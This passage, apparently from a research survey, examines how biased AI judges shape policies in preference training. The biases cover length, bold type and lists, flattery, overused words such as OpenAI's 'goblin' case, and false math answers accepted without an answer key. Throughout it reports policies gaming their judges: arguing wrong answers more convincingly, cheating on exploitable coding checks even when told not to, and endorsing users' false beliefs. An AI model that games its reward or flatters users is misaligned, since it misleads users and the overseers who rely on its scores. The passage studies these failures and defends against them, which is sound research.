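This worked on Stack. The correlation between reward and length fell from 0.55 to −0.09, and the policy's answers averaged 148 tokens, down from 203 before training. Its answers also beat the ordinary PPO policy's 57% of the time. On WebGPT the correlation disappeared too, but the reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely better than guessing, and Singhal and colleagues report no policy for it. On RLCD the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62, and answers still grew from 59 tokens to 82.

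RLCD shows that a reward model can prefer long answers even without a length imbalance in its training data. It may have learned to reward features such as examples or explanations. Within a matched pair, these features can favor the shorter answer as often as the longer one, but among a policy's own answers, the longer ones probably contain more of them.

Lu and colleagues instead trained Tülu 2 13B on completely imbalanced data, once on 27,000 UltraFeedback pairs in which the longer answer had won and once on 27,000 in which the shorter had won. They repeated both runs with SamPO, their modified loss, which compares an equal number of tokens from each answer. The scores below are averages over five benchmarks of mathematics, instruction following, knowledge and truthfulness. Before DPO, the model averaged 49.7.

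| Training pairs | DPO | SamPO |
|---|---|---|
| Longer answer won | 51.0 | 50.8 |
| Shorter answer won | 40.6 | 49.7 |
| Full dataset | 52.0 | 52.8 |

Training with DPO on short preferred responses cut the model's instruction-following score from 37.2 to 6.0. Some of the instructions set a minimum length, such as 400 words, so a model that had learned to be brief would fail them. But its mathematics and truthfulness scores also fell, and brevity alone is a less convincing explanation for those drops.

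In the pairs with short winners, the shorter answer always wins, so length predicts the label perfectly. Lu and colleagues are therefore wrong to write that these pairs remove length as a distinguishing feature. Neither subset is balanced by length. They also don't report how long the trained models' answers were, so the experiment can't show that one subset made the model wordy and the other made it terse.

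It does show that DPO responds unevenly to length cues. A perfect cue in favor of long answers did not lower scores on these benchmarks, while the opposite cue lowered them by 9 points. The altered loss recovered those 9 points with the same pairs and labels, so the original loss must be responsible for much of the collapse.

### What DPO's summed probabilities add

DPO's implicit reward for an answer is a sum over its tokens. Write $\ell_t$ for the log of the policy's probability of token $t$ divided by the starting model's, and $T_w$ and $T_l$ for the number of tokens in the winner and the loser. The margin that DPO tries to widen is

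$$\Delta = \beta \sum_{t=1}^{T_w} \ell_t^{\,w} \;-\; \beta \sum_{t=1}^{T_l} \ell_t^{\,l}$$

Suppose training has raised the log-probability of every token in both answers by 0.01. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a winner of 300 tokens and a loser of 100 have a margin of 0.2, even though the increase per token is the same in both. If the shorter answer is the winner, the margin is −0.2. Lu and colleagues argue that DPO therefore overestimates the reward of long winners and underestimates that of short ones, and that the overestimated rewards dominate training.

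The argument has gaps. If training has lowered the probability of both answers, which DPO can do, the signs reverse and the long winner looks worse. DPO also gives a pair less weight as its margin grows, so an overestimated reward by itself reduces the pair's influence. However, the number of tokens whose probability the pair changes grows with length. These effects oppose each other, and we can't tell from the formula alone which is stronger.

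A very simple model gives a cleaner answer for the start of training. Let a single number $s$ control the policy's length, namely the log-odds of writing another token instead of stopping, and let $q$ be the chance of stopping after any given token. At the start every margin is zero and every pair has the same weight, so DPO pushes $s$ upward with a force of

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\; q\; \mathbb{E}\left[T_w - T_l\right]$$

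In this model, DPO initially has no effect on response length if the winning and losing responses are equally long on average. If their average lengths differ slightly, DPO pushes slightly toward the length of the winners, and this can add up over many steps. Later in training, the pairs take on different weights, so DPO could start to change response length even if the averages are equal.

Changing the loss while keeping the data gives a direct but imperfect estimate of the loss's contribution to length. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, Tülu 2 13B's answers grew from 262 to 372 tokens with DPO but only to 339 with SamPO, which removes 30% of the growth. A variant that averages over tokens reached 283, which removes about 80%. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports answers 10% to 40% shorter with another correction. These figures don't isolate the wordiness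 caused by summing over tokens, because a loss that ignores length will also suppress a preference for longer answers learned from the labels.

DPO's sums over token probabilities can make answers longer, but answers can lengthen without them. PPO's reward model gives each answer a single score, with no such sum, and on WebGPT PPO lengthened answers twice as much as DPO did.

### When a 7- or 8-billion-parameter model labels its own answers

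Labels from a smaller model look very different from GPT-4's. Chen and colleagues took models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, already trained with DPO on UltraFeedback. Each model wrote several answers to each prompt and scored them with its own implicit reward. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers became the winner and loser for another round of DPO. In the dataset they plotted, winners were on average 1,031 characters longer than losers, or roughly 170 words.

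The judge here was the policy itself, not a smaller model. The result is still striking because the preferred responses in this judge's training data were hardly longer than the rejected ones. Its strong preference for length must have come from training that amplified this slight imbalance, from the sum over tokens in its implicit reward, or from both.

How the pairs were chosen also widened the gap. Suppose the lengths of a policy's answers have a standard deviation of 500 characters, and the judge's scores correlate with length at 0.5. If both are normally distributed and the judge compares two random answers, the winner is on average about 280 characters longer than the loser. If the pair is instead the best and worst of eight answers, the average difference is about 710 characters. The judge's bias is the same in both cases, but the second dataset trains the model toward longer answers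 two and a half times as strongly.

Chen and colleagues warn that repeated rounds compound the effect. A developer can anticipate this by comparing the lengths of preferred and rejected responses in each new batch of labels before training on it.

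## Style: lists, emphasis, flattery and favorite words

Besides length, a judge can reward headings, bold type, emojis, stock praise and favorite words without weighing what an answer says. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which two models were asked to categorize a news headline about a Banksy exhibition. Both answered "Arts & Culture", one in bold and one in plain type, and the bold answer won.

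A preference like this passes easily to the policy because bold type, like length, is visible in the answer itself and looks the same whatever the question is. Pairs about recipes and tax law both provide evidence about the same bonus $b$, but knowing what makes a recipe good helps little in judging tax advice. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) makes a similar argument about length, which fits into a single score more easily than a subtler virtue such as conciseness.

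Changing style also takes little KL divergence. If a policy already does something in a share $p$ of its answers to a prompt, doing it every time takes $\log(1/p)$ nats. Always using bold takes 2.3 nats if 10% of answers already have it. Always giving a right answer that the policy reaches once in a thousand attempts takes 6.9 nats, and the policy has to find that answer separately for each question, while it can use bold in the same way for all of them.

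### Which formats judges favor

To measure these preferences, Zhang and colleagues collected answers that used a format, removed the format, and had judges compare the two versions. Each format had 200 pairs. An indifferent judge would favor the formatted version 50% of the time, with ties counted as half a win. These are some of the results:

| Judge | Bold | List | Emoji | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
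| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% | 87.3% |
| Skywork-Critic (8B) | 99.3% | 88.8% | 97.3% | 75.0% |
| ArmoRM (8B) | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% | 27.0% |
| FsfairX (8B) | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% | 64.5% |
| Zephyr's implicit reward (7B) | 37.5% | 50.0% | 26.5% | 58.0% |

(The list column is the least reliable. A fuller breakdown in the same paper implies 71% for GPT-4 Turbo and 82% for Zephyr.)

Most of these judges preferred bold type, but they differed on emojis, which GPT-4 Turbo strongly favored and FsfairX strongly disfavored, so a developer can't assume that a new judge will have the same preferences as others. The win rates also don't measure how strong a preference is. A reward model almost never gives two answers exactly the same score, so a tiny bonus for bold could produce a 98% win rate. GPT-4 Turbo, by contrast, could declare a tie, and did so on 53% of the list pairs.

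Newer judges have similar biases. *A Systematic Evaluation of Bias Mitigation Strategies in LLM-as-a-Judge Pipelines* (Soumik, 2026) tested five judges on pairs of texts with the same content, one in markdown (markup for headings, lists and bold) and one in plain prose. The share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for plain prose was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.40 for Llama 3.3-70B and 0.10 for GPT-4o. This bias was larger than the bias toward length in every judge except Llama. Two people compared 30 of the pairs and chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while four of the five judges chose it in 73% to 97% of the same pairs.

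None of those judges is small. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested four smaller ones, reward models of 2 to 27 billion parameters, alongside GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one of five features: length, list structure, jargon, vagueness or agreement with the user. For each feature, they compared the models' choices on 100 pairs with the majority vote of three people.

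The models' choices went against the human majority 39.4% of the time on average, and the reward models disagreed with it over 50% of the time on jargon and vagueness. Some disagreement is unavoidable, since a vote of three people on two nearly equal answers is close to a coin toss. The correlations are better evidence of bias. On average across the five features, a strong reward model preferred answers with more of a feature (a correlation of +0.36), while people slightly preferred answers with less (−0.12).

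Lists were the exception, because the reward models preferred them about as often as people did. That conflicts with the mild human preference in Soumik's study, although two annotators and 30 pairs are too few to be conclusive. Bharadwaj and colleagues report only averages over the four reward models, which hide any effect of model size, and they did not train any policies.

### How few biased pairs it takes

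Zhang and colleagues also traced a format bias from the labels to the policy. They deleted every example containing bold type or lists from a set of UltraFeedback pairs and trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on the rest. Then they added a small number of pairs in which a formatted answer was preferred to the same answer without the formatting.

| Biased pairs added | Bold wins | List wins |
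|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

Each column comes from separate runs with only one kind of pair. The full dataset had 71,600 pairs, so 0.70% is at most about 500 pairs.

The reward formula $r + b\varphi$ makes the result less surprising. A pair provides direct evidence about $b$ only if its answers differ in $\varphi$. After the deletions, none of the remaining pairs had answers that differed in their use of lists, so all the direct evidence about lists came from the added 0.70%, and every one of those pairs favored lists. In an ordinary dataset, other pairs would contradict some of the biased ones.

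A developer who wants to know what a model could learn about a style from a dataset should therefore look only at the pairs where one answer has that style and the other doesn't. Bharadwaj and colleagues counted such pairs in a sample of 2,500 from the data behind their reward models. The answer with a list won 65.5% of the time, and the answer with jargon won 54.4% of the time. Yet the reward models favored jargon far more often than people did, so some of the amplification may occur before any policy is trained.

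### What the policies did with the bias

The biased reward models changed the policies' answers in every setup Zhang and colleagues tried. In best-of-n sampling from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a reward model biased toward bold text and lists raised the share of answers with bold from 42.8% to 51.9%, and with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%, as $n$ grew.

Training had a larger effect on a version of Llama-3-8B that had received only supervised training and rarely used bold. Zhang and colleagues trained separate copies with one round of DPO, three rounds of DPO with fresh answers and a new reference model each round, and PPO. The one-round and three-round runs used the same total number of prompts.

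| Policy | Bold | List | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | School math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% | 76.9% |
| DPO, one round | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% | 79.4% |
| DPO, three rounds | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% | 80.5% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% | 73.6% |

One round of training multiplied the odds of bold type by about 12, and three rounds by about 100. School math scores changed by less than 4 points, which fits the claim that format is easier to change than ability. Length-corrected win rates tripled, but the judge was GPT-4, which also favors bold type and lists, so the win rates don't show how much of the gain was in quality.

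Heavy use of bold may not depend on the planted pairs. Zhang and colleagues also measured a public model that other researchers had trained from the same starting point, using iterative DPO and a reward model fitted to a larger collection of preference data. The public model used bold in 41.5% of its answers, more than any policy trained on the deliberately biased reward. The reward models here had the same number of parameters as the policies, so the experiments show how a style bias passes from a reward model to a policy, but not whether a smaller judge makes it worse.

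*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) describes a run closer to the small-judge case. Training Qwen3-4B directly on a self-verification signal raised its score for repeated phrases from 11.5 to 13.6, and stray non-English tokens appeared in its stories. The paper treats both as signs of reward hacking, since a judge that overlooks repetition does not train the policy to avoid it.

### Agreement with the user

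Flattery is partly style and partly content. An answer that opens with "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!" may still be accurate, and an answer may endorse a false belief without any praise. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats stock praise and sycophancy separately. Counting phrases is enough to measure stock praise, but measuring sycophancy requires checking whether the situation warranted what the model endorsed.

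Judges seem to rate agreement more highly than people do. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested questions that expressed an opinion, such as whether modern art is just lazy. GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude preferred the more agreeable answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. The reward models, trained on existing preference data, were close to the human rate. Replacing them with a general-purpose judge could therefore make labels more favorable to flattery. Shapira and colleagues' covariance result implies that the policy would then become more flattering if its own flattering answers tended to score higher.

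Human labels don't guarantee protection against flattery either. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, summarized by Wu and colleagues, 2,405 participants preferred and trusted validating assistants more, and the validation made them less willing to accept responsibility or repair a conflict. Bharadwaj and colleagues' raters didn't share this preference, perhaps because they were comparing answers to other people's questions.

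Training a model to change its tone can also change what it says. Wu and colleagues also report a study by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, who fine-tuned five models to sound warmer. The models' error rates on consequential tasks rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, and they affirmed false beliefs more often, especially when the user expressed sadness. Their scores on standard benchmarks remained intact, so those benchmarks would not have revealed the problem. The study trained for warmth directly, without a judge, but a judge that rewards a warm tone could plausibly have a similar effect.

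### Overused words and preference training

Soon after ChatGPT's release, readers noticed that language models overused words such as "delve" and "intricate". In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), Juzek and Ward suggested, based on tests with Llama models, that preference training was a cause. They also asked 201 participants in India to choose between abstracts with and without such words, but that study did not establish the mechanism.

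Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, had two versions of Llama 3.2-3B continue the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020. One version was from before instruction and preference training, and the other was from after. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 uses per million words in the earlier version's text to 51.4 in the later version's, and "underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9. Of the 814 words that the later version used significantly more than the earlier one, 813 were also more common in its text than in the real second halves.

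The comparison can't separate the effect of preference training from that of the other training the second version received, so Juzek and Ward ran an experiment. Participants chose between two abstracts of similar length and content, one with many of these words and one with few. They chose the abstract with many of the words in 52.4% of the 4,039 ratings that remained after exclusions.

That evidence is weaker than it looks. The preference is significant in a simple test that treats all the ratings as independent. But Juzek and Ward also fitted a regression that allows for differences between participants and between abstracts, and they tested its estimate of 52.4% against zero instead of 50%. Based on the reported figures, the estimate is only about 1.5 standard errors above 50%, which isn't significant by the usual standard.

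The small size of the preference is another difficulty. A 52.4% win rate corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.1. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the ideal policy would multiply the odds of a word-heavy answer by 2.6, but "nuanced" became more than 80 times as common. Weaker penalties or repeated rounds of training could produce such a rise. However, abstracts containing "nuanced" won only 46.6% of their comparisons, perhaps because participants had come to recognize it as a sign of AI writing by 2025. Preference training remains a plausible cause of word overuse, but these experiments don't establish it, and they used human raters, not AI judges.

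The words that models overuse also change. *SlopBench* (2026) checked 16 kinds of stock wording and found that the median model used six of them, including three of the best known, no more often than people do. A fixed list will therefore miss new favorites. *Antislop* (2025) avoids this by comparing a model's creative writing with human text and collecting the 120 words and 80 short phrases that the model overuses most.

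### OpenAI's goblins

The best-documented case of a reward for style producing a favorite word comes from OpenAI. *Where the goblins came from*, published on April 29, 2026, explains why the company's models had begun to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was too familiar in conversation, and OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but the increases didn't seem alarming at the time.

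The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found that it was concentrated in "Nerdy", a personality that ChatGPT users could select and whose instructions described a playful and enthusiastic mentor. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so the word appeared about 78 times as often per response with the personality as without it.

OpenAI then used its coding tool, Codex, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style scored the outputs with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined. That figure is a share of datasets, not individual comparisons, and OpenAI doesn't report how much higher the scores were.

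Training applied this reward only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality. But as mentions of creatures increased under that prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it. OpenAI also describes a feedback loop in which the reward made creature words more common in the model's outputs, some of those outputs were used as supervised training examples, and the next model learned the habit from them. The supervised training data for GPT-5.5 contained many instances of "goblin" and "gremlin", and OpenAI identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as other tics.

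OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data. But GPT-5.5 had already started training, and it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never launched with the personality. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex telling the model not to mention such creatures unless they are clearly relevant. The Decoder quotes the instruction in *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*.

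The case shows that a reward for style can change a model's writing even where the reward doesn't apply. The evidence is that the habit grew in parallel with and without the Nerdy prompt, though OpenAI doesn't publish a comparison run without the reward. The feedback loop's role is less certain. GPT-5.5 could have kept the habit because of reused outputs, but its training began before OpenAI found the cause, so the original reward may also have affected it directly.

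OpenAI doesn't say what kind of model produced the reward, or whether it was small. The case suggests that a small judge's taste could spread in the same way, but it isn't evidence that small judges are more prone to such tastes.

### When a habit spreads to other prompts

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how such habits spread in a controlled setting. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B on answers containing the word "goblin", using a single system prompt in each run, and then measured how often the word appeared under other prompts. When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", the Llama model used the word in 60.1% of answers under that prompt and 50.5% under the others. When the training prompt described a playful mentor, much like OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, the habit was mostly limited to that prompt, where the word appeared about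 62 percentage points more often than under the others.

This seems to contradict what happened at OpenAI, but Zhao and colleagues' next experiment suggests an explanation. If a model had already learned the goblin habit without a system prompt, the effects of further training under specific prompts spread widely to other prompts. The average gap between the training prompt and the others fell from 63.5 points to 4.8. OpenAI's models could likewise have already learned the habit from outputs reused in general training data.

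The training method may also matter, because these models learned from example answers, not from a reward. Zhao and colleagues also used GRPO, which does train on a reward, to train Qwen3-4B on coding problems with an automatic check that the model could exploit. After training under a single programmer prompt, the model cheated in 49.8% of its answers under that prompt and in 53.6% under a prompt that explicitly forbade cheating.

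## False answers accepted: when the policy learns to sound right

A judge that scores a solution to a math problem often sees the problem and the solution but no answer key. If it solves the problem itself, it can compare results. Otherwise, it has to rely on fluent prose, a confident tone and plausible steps. These usually accompany right answers, but they can also lead the judge to accept a wrong one.

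Training a policy with a judge that accepts false answers can have three effects that are easy to confuse. The policy may make more errors, make the same errors but argue for them more convincingly, or admit doubt less often.

Simple accounting shows why a policy might learn to argue better instead of getting more answers right. Let $a$ be the share of the policy's answers that are right, $t$ the share of right answers the judge accepts, and $f$ the share of wrong answers it accepts. The judge's pass rate is then

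$$p = a\,t + (1-a)\,f$$

Suppose a policy answers correctly a fraction $a$ of the time, and the judge accepts a fraction $t$ of right answers and $f$ of wrong ones. Raising accuracy by one point adds $t-f$ points to the pass rate, and raising false acceptance by one point adds $1-a$. If the policy is right 21% of the time and the judge accepts 96% of right answers and 65% of wrong ones, a point of false acceptance raises the pass rate about two and a half times as much as a point of accuracy. False acceptance is probably also easier to raise, because a convincing style, such as the use of bold type, works on many questions at once.

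### Questions the judge can't answer

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a judge's verdicts depend on its own ability. Finance professionals wrote 160 business and finance questions with reference answers, and the researchers added 40 math and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six language models answered all 200 questions, and three people marked each response right or wrong. Five of the six models then served as judges.

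Without a reference answer, the judges agreed closely with the experts only on questions the judges had answered correctly. Letting a judge write its own reference didn't solve this. When GPT-4o used its own answer as the reference on questions it had got wrong, its verdicts on pairs of answers agreed with the experts' at a Cohen's kappa of only 0.16, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

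A correct reference helped every judge. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the judges' agreement with the experts was as follows:

| Reference given to the judge | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|
| Written by a person | 0.69 |
| Written by GPT-4o and verified | 0.61 |
| From an unrelated question | 0.50 |
| None | 0.46 |
| Deliberately wrong | 0.21 |

Qwen 2.5 7B could judge better with a human-written reference answer than GPT-4o did without one, although Qwen had answered only 46% of the finance questions correctly and GPT-4o had answered 68%. A developer with an answer key can therefore get good verdicts from a small judge, but the key has to be right. When Krumdick and colleagues checked the reference answers GPT-4 had written for 40 MT-Bench questions, they found that 15 were wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning.

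Giving the judge a reference answer has limits too. *Judging Against the Reference* (January 2026) reports that judges often fail to follow a reference that contradicts the answer they would otherwise give. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) found that a reference helps when only one answer is acceptable. On 500 test pairs, it raised a judge's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on right and on wrong items) from 64.5% to 91.9%, partly because a correct answer simply repeats the reference. For summaries, where many different versions can be acceptable, the reference led the judge to flag more correct sentences as errors, though the increase was statistically significant under one scoring method but not another.

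### The pass rate rises and accuracy doesn't

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, July 2026) reports experiments in which a policy trains against verdicts given without a reference. The policies were Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, and the task was GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. Each policy was its own judge, so these experiments don't involve a smaller judge.

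In each round, the policy wrote four answers to each of 128 training questions and then judged them. DPO then trained it on pairs of accepted and rejected answers. The policy had to answer in a short structured format with its built-in reasoning turned off, which kept accuracy low. An automatic check compared final answers with the answer key, but neither the judge nor the training used its results.

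After two rounds, the 4-billion-parameter model's pass rate on the 1,319 test problems had risen from 71.6% to 93.8%, averaged over three runs, but its accuracy had gone from 20.9% to 20.2%.

Training changed the judge along with the policy, so the judge might simply have become more lenient. Zhou ruled this out by having the untrained model judge the answers from before and after training. On a subset of 128 problems, the untrained judge's false acceptance rate rose from 65% to 89% with the 4-billion-parameter model, and from 44% to 93% with the 8-billion-parameter one. The number of wrong answers hardly changed, which makes this the clearest case of wrong answers becoming better argued without becoming more common. The wrong answers that the judge accepted were shorter on average after training, so length doesn't explain why it accepted them.

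A control run used the same algorithm and data but rewarded answers that matched the key. The gap between pass rate and accuracy barely changed, so DPO alone doesn't cause the inflation. But even this run raised accuracy by only 3 points. The setup gave the policy little chance to become more accurate under any reward, so the rise in false acceptance is more informative than the flat accuracy.

### How large the gap can get

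By the formula for the pass rate, the gap between pass rate and accuracy is

$$p - a = (1-a)\,f - a\,(1-t) \;\le\; 1-a$$

The gap can't exceed the share of answers that are wrong, because wrong answers are the only ones whose acceptance widens it. Zhou compared this limit, calculated from the accuracy before training, with the gap after training:

| Model and task | Accuracy before | Limit on the gap | Gap after |
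|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, short format | 20.9% | 79.1 points | 73.5 points |
| Qwen3-8B, short format | 32.0% | 68.0 points | 62.0 points |
| Qwen3-4B, with reasoning | 83.6% | 16.4 points | 8.6 points |
| Qwen3-4B, TruthfulQA | 89.3% | 10.7 points | −4.1 points |

TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. With reasoning, the judge still accepted 54% of wrong answers after training, but there were few wrong answers. A policy is therefore most exposed to this error on tasks it usually fails, which are often the tasks a developer most wants to improve.

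Zhou calls the limit falsifiable, which is true of the version in the table because it assumes that training doesn't lower accuracy. If the limit is calculated from current accuracy, it can't be falsified, since a pass rate can't exceed 100%.

### The errors fool other judges too

A developer might hope that a different judge would catch these errors. Zhou gave the 4-billion-parameter policy's answers to four other models and measured how many of the wrong ones they accepted, with these results from one run:

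| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the policy itself) | 65% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 83% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 44% | 55% |

If the three judges in the last row had erred independently, they would have unanimously accepted only 47% of the wrong answers after training. Their errors overlap, presumably because all three respond to the same signs of plausibility. Zhou proves that if they do, voting doesn't help with the most plausible wrong answers under any rule where an extra vote to accept never makes the panel reject. Every judge is nearly certain to accept those answers, so the panel is too.

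Training against the panel made the problem worse and did not change accuracy. The share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted rose from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which was not used in the reward, rose from 56% to 85%.

### A judge that answers first

Zhou then told the judge to solve the problem itself and to reject the policy's answer if uncertain. This helped little, and the judge still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. Zhou next required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing the two, and to accept the policy's answer only if they matched. False acceptance fell to 1.2%, even though the judge could see the policy's answer throughout. Hiding the policy's answer until the judge had solved the problem worked equally well, and the judge still accepted 97% of right answers.

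A judge that solves the problem independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so its false acceptance rate can't exceed its error rate, which was 7% here. Zhou concludes that the judge could already solve the problems, and that seeing a finished answer anchored its verdict.

Anchoring may be only part of the explanation, as the judge may also have had no space to work out the answer. The ordinary prompt asked for a score followed by an explanation, and the instruction to solve the problem was added to that prompt. Space to work makes a large difference to this model, which solved 93% of the problems as an independent solver but only 21% in the short format it used as a policy. In a related experiment, the ordinary judge could write 256 tokens, while the independent solver could write 2,048 and had its reasoning turned on.

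Having the judge commit to its own answer before judging also works as a training reward. In three runs with Qwen3-4B, this independent solver accepted none of the roughly 380 wrong answers in the checks. The method prevented the false acceptances, but the policy's math accuracy stayed flat.

The related experiment did involve a smaller judge. When the policy, Gemma-3-12B, judged its own answers, false acceptance rose sharply in three of five runs. When Qwen3-4B, a third of the policy's size, judged by solving the problems independently, false acceptance stayed near 0.5% in all three of its runs. But when the same Qwen model was shown the finished answers in the ordinary way, it accepted 62% and 64% of the wrong answers from two of the runs where false acceptance had risen.

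Having the judge commit to its own solution first only helps if the judge can solve the task. On programming problems, Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B write 16 programs per problem, kept one that the judge accepted, and ran hidden tests on it. When the same model served as judge, it accepted the selected programs 58.8 points more often than they passed the tests. Committing to a solution first raised this gap to 63.7 points, because most of the small judge's own solutions were wrong. With an 8-billion-parameter judge, it lowered the gap from 37.8 points to 22.7. The method also requires a final answer that a program can match or a test that it can run, and an essay doesn't provide either.

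### Weaker judges and falling accuracy

Zhou's judge was as able as the policy. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (October 2026), Wang asked whether the speed and extent of false acceptance depend on the judge's own ability or on the gap between policy and judge. Wang used GRPO without a KL penalty to train two Qwen2.5 policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on GSM8K against frozen judges. The judge was given a problem and a solution and had to answer, without reasoning first, whether the final answer was correct. The reward was how strongly it favored "Yes" over "No".

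The table shows results for the smaller policy with seven judges. Ranking accuracy is the chance that a judge scores a right answer from the untrained policy above a wrong one, and guessing would give 0.5. Wang set each judge's threshold so that it accepted 80% of right answers at the start of training, when the policy's accuracy was 33%.

| Judge | Ranking accuracy | Wrong answers accepted, start → steps 101–150 | Policy's accuracy at step 150 |
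|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.89 | 16% → 47% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.84 | 27% → 86% | 25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.84 | 28% → 76% | 30% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.83 | 27% → 89% | 21% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.76 | 45% → 91% | 11% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.76 | 43% → 99% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.74 | 45% → 99% | 9% |

With the strongest judge, accuracy held steady while false acceptance roughly tripled, but with the three weakest judges, accuracy collapsed. This is probably because once a judge accepts nearly everything, the remaining score differences have little to do with correctness, and GRPO still enlarges them. In the OLMo-2-1B run, the gap between acceptance and accuracy also exceeded Zhou's limit, which is 67 points when calculated from starting accuracy. The judge ended up accepting virtually all the test answers when only 2% were right, a gap of 98 points.

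The evidence suggests that the judge itself matters more than the size gap between judge and policy. Wang chose two pairs of runs in advance to separate these explanations. In one pair, the 0.5-billion-parameter policy trained against a judge about six times its size, and the 1.5-billion-parameter policy trained against one about five times its size. If a wider gap protected the judge, the first judge should have taken at least as long to fool as the second, but it was fooled about 3.5 times sooner. The results of the other pair pointed the same way. Across all 12 combinations of policy and judge, judges with better ranking accuracy were fooled less deeply (a correlation of −0.69), but 12 combinations are too few to rule out the gap as the cause.

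Only one of Wang's judges was smaller than its policy. Qwen3-0.6B judged the 1.5-billion-parameter policy and solved the test problems about as often as the policy did (58.5% against 61%). It ended up accepting 99% of wrong answers, and the policy's accuracy fell to 46.5%. A judge the same size as the policy produced similar results, with 98% of wrong answers accepted and accuracy at 43%. The smaller judge also came from a different model family, so this comparison is weak evidence about the effect of size alone.

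A developer could easily have missed the problem, because the accuracy of the answers sampled in training rose at first in 11 of the 12 combinations, by as much as 24 points. In the four combinations Wang checked, most of the increase came from random samples becoming more like the policy's most probable answer, while the accuracy of that answer hardly changed. Rewarding truly correct answers caused the same early rise. After 150 steps, that reward had also raised the accuracy of the larger policy's most probable answers by 5.4 points, but the smaller policy's gain of 2.2 points could be chance.

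### Does the policy copy its judge's ignorance?

Wang tested whether a policy picks up its judge's weaknesses, so that a judge that is bad at arithmetic trains a policy that makes arithmetic mistakes. Wang sorted wrong answers that the judges had accepted by the first error in each. Arithmetic slips came first in a minority of them: 10 of 40 answers under the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge, 12 of 40 under the 3-billion and 9 of 40 under the 7-billion.

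That is no sign of copying, but the sample is small. Each share has a margin of error of about 13 or 14 percentage points, and a single AI model sorted the answers. The most common first error was a wrong setup, such as a missing step or the wrong operation, which occurred in 127 of all 220 answers sorted.

Judges also accept some errors that are hard to explain by a lack of ability. The 7-billion-parameter judge accepted a solution that added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41. Zhou's judge accepted most of the wrong answers to problems that it could nearly always solve on its own.

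A better description is that the policy supplies the errors and the judge fails to discourage them. A judge's knowledge still matters, since Krumdick and colleagues found that verdicts were least reliable on questions the judge couldn't answer. But a judge that doesn't know the answer accepts many different wrong ones, so it doesn't steer the policy toward a particular error. The errors needn't be very convincing, because a judge that accepts 99% of wrong answers puts little pressure on the policy to argue them well. The errors that Wang's policies developed against the 1.5-billion-parameter judge were hardly better than earlier errors at fooling a Llama judge, or were worse at it. Those developed against the two larger Qwen judges fooled it somewhat more often.

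Factual questions may work differently from math problems. A judge that has firmly learned a false date will reject the true date and reward the false one every time. *Judging Against the Reference* suggests that even an answer key may not correct such a judge. The judge could therefore teach a particular falsehood even if each rewarded answer affected only its own training question. Math problems can't show whether this happens, because their numbers change each time.

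### People as the judges

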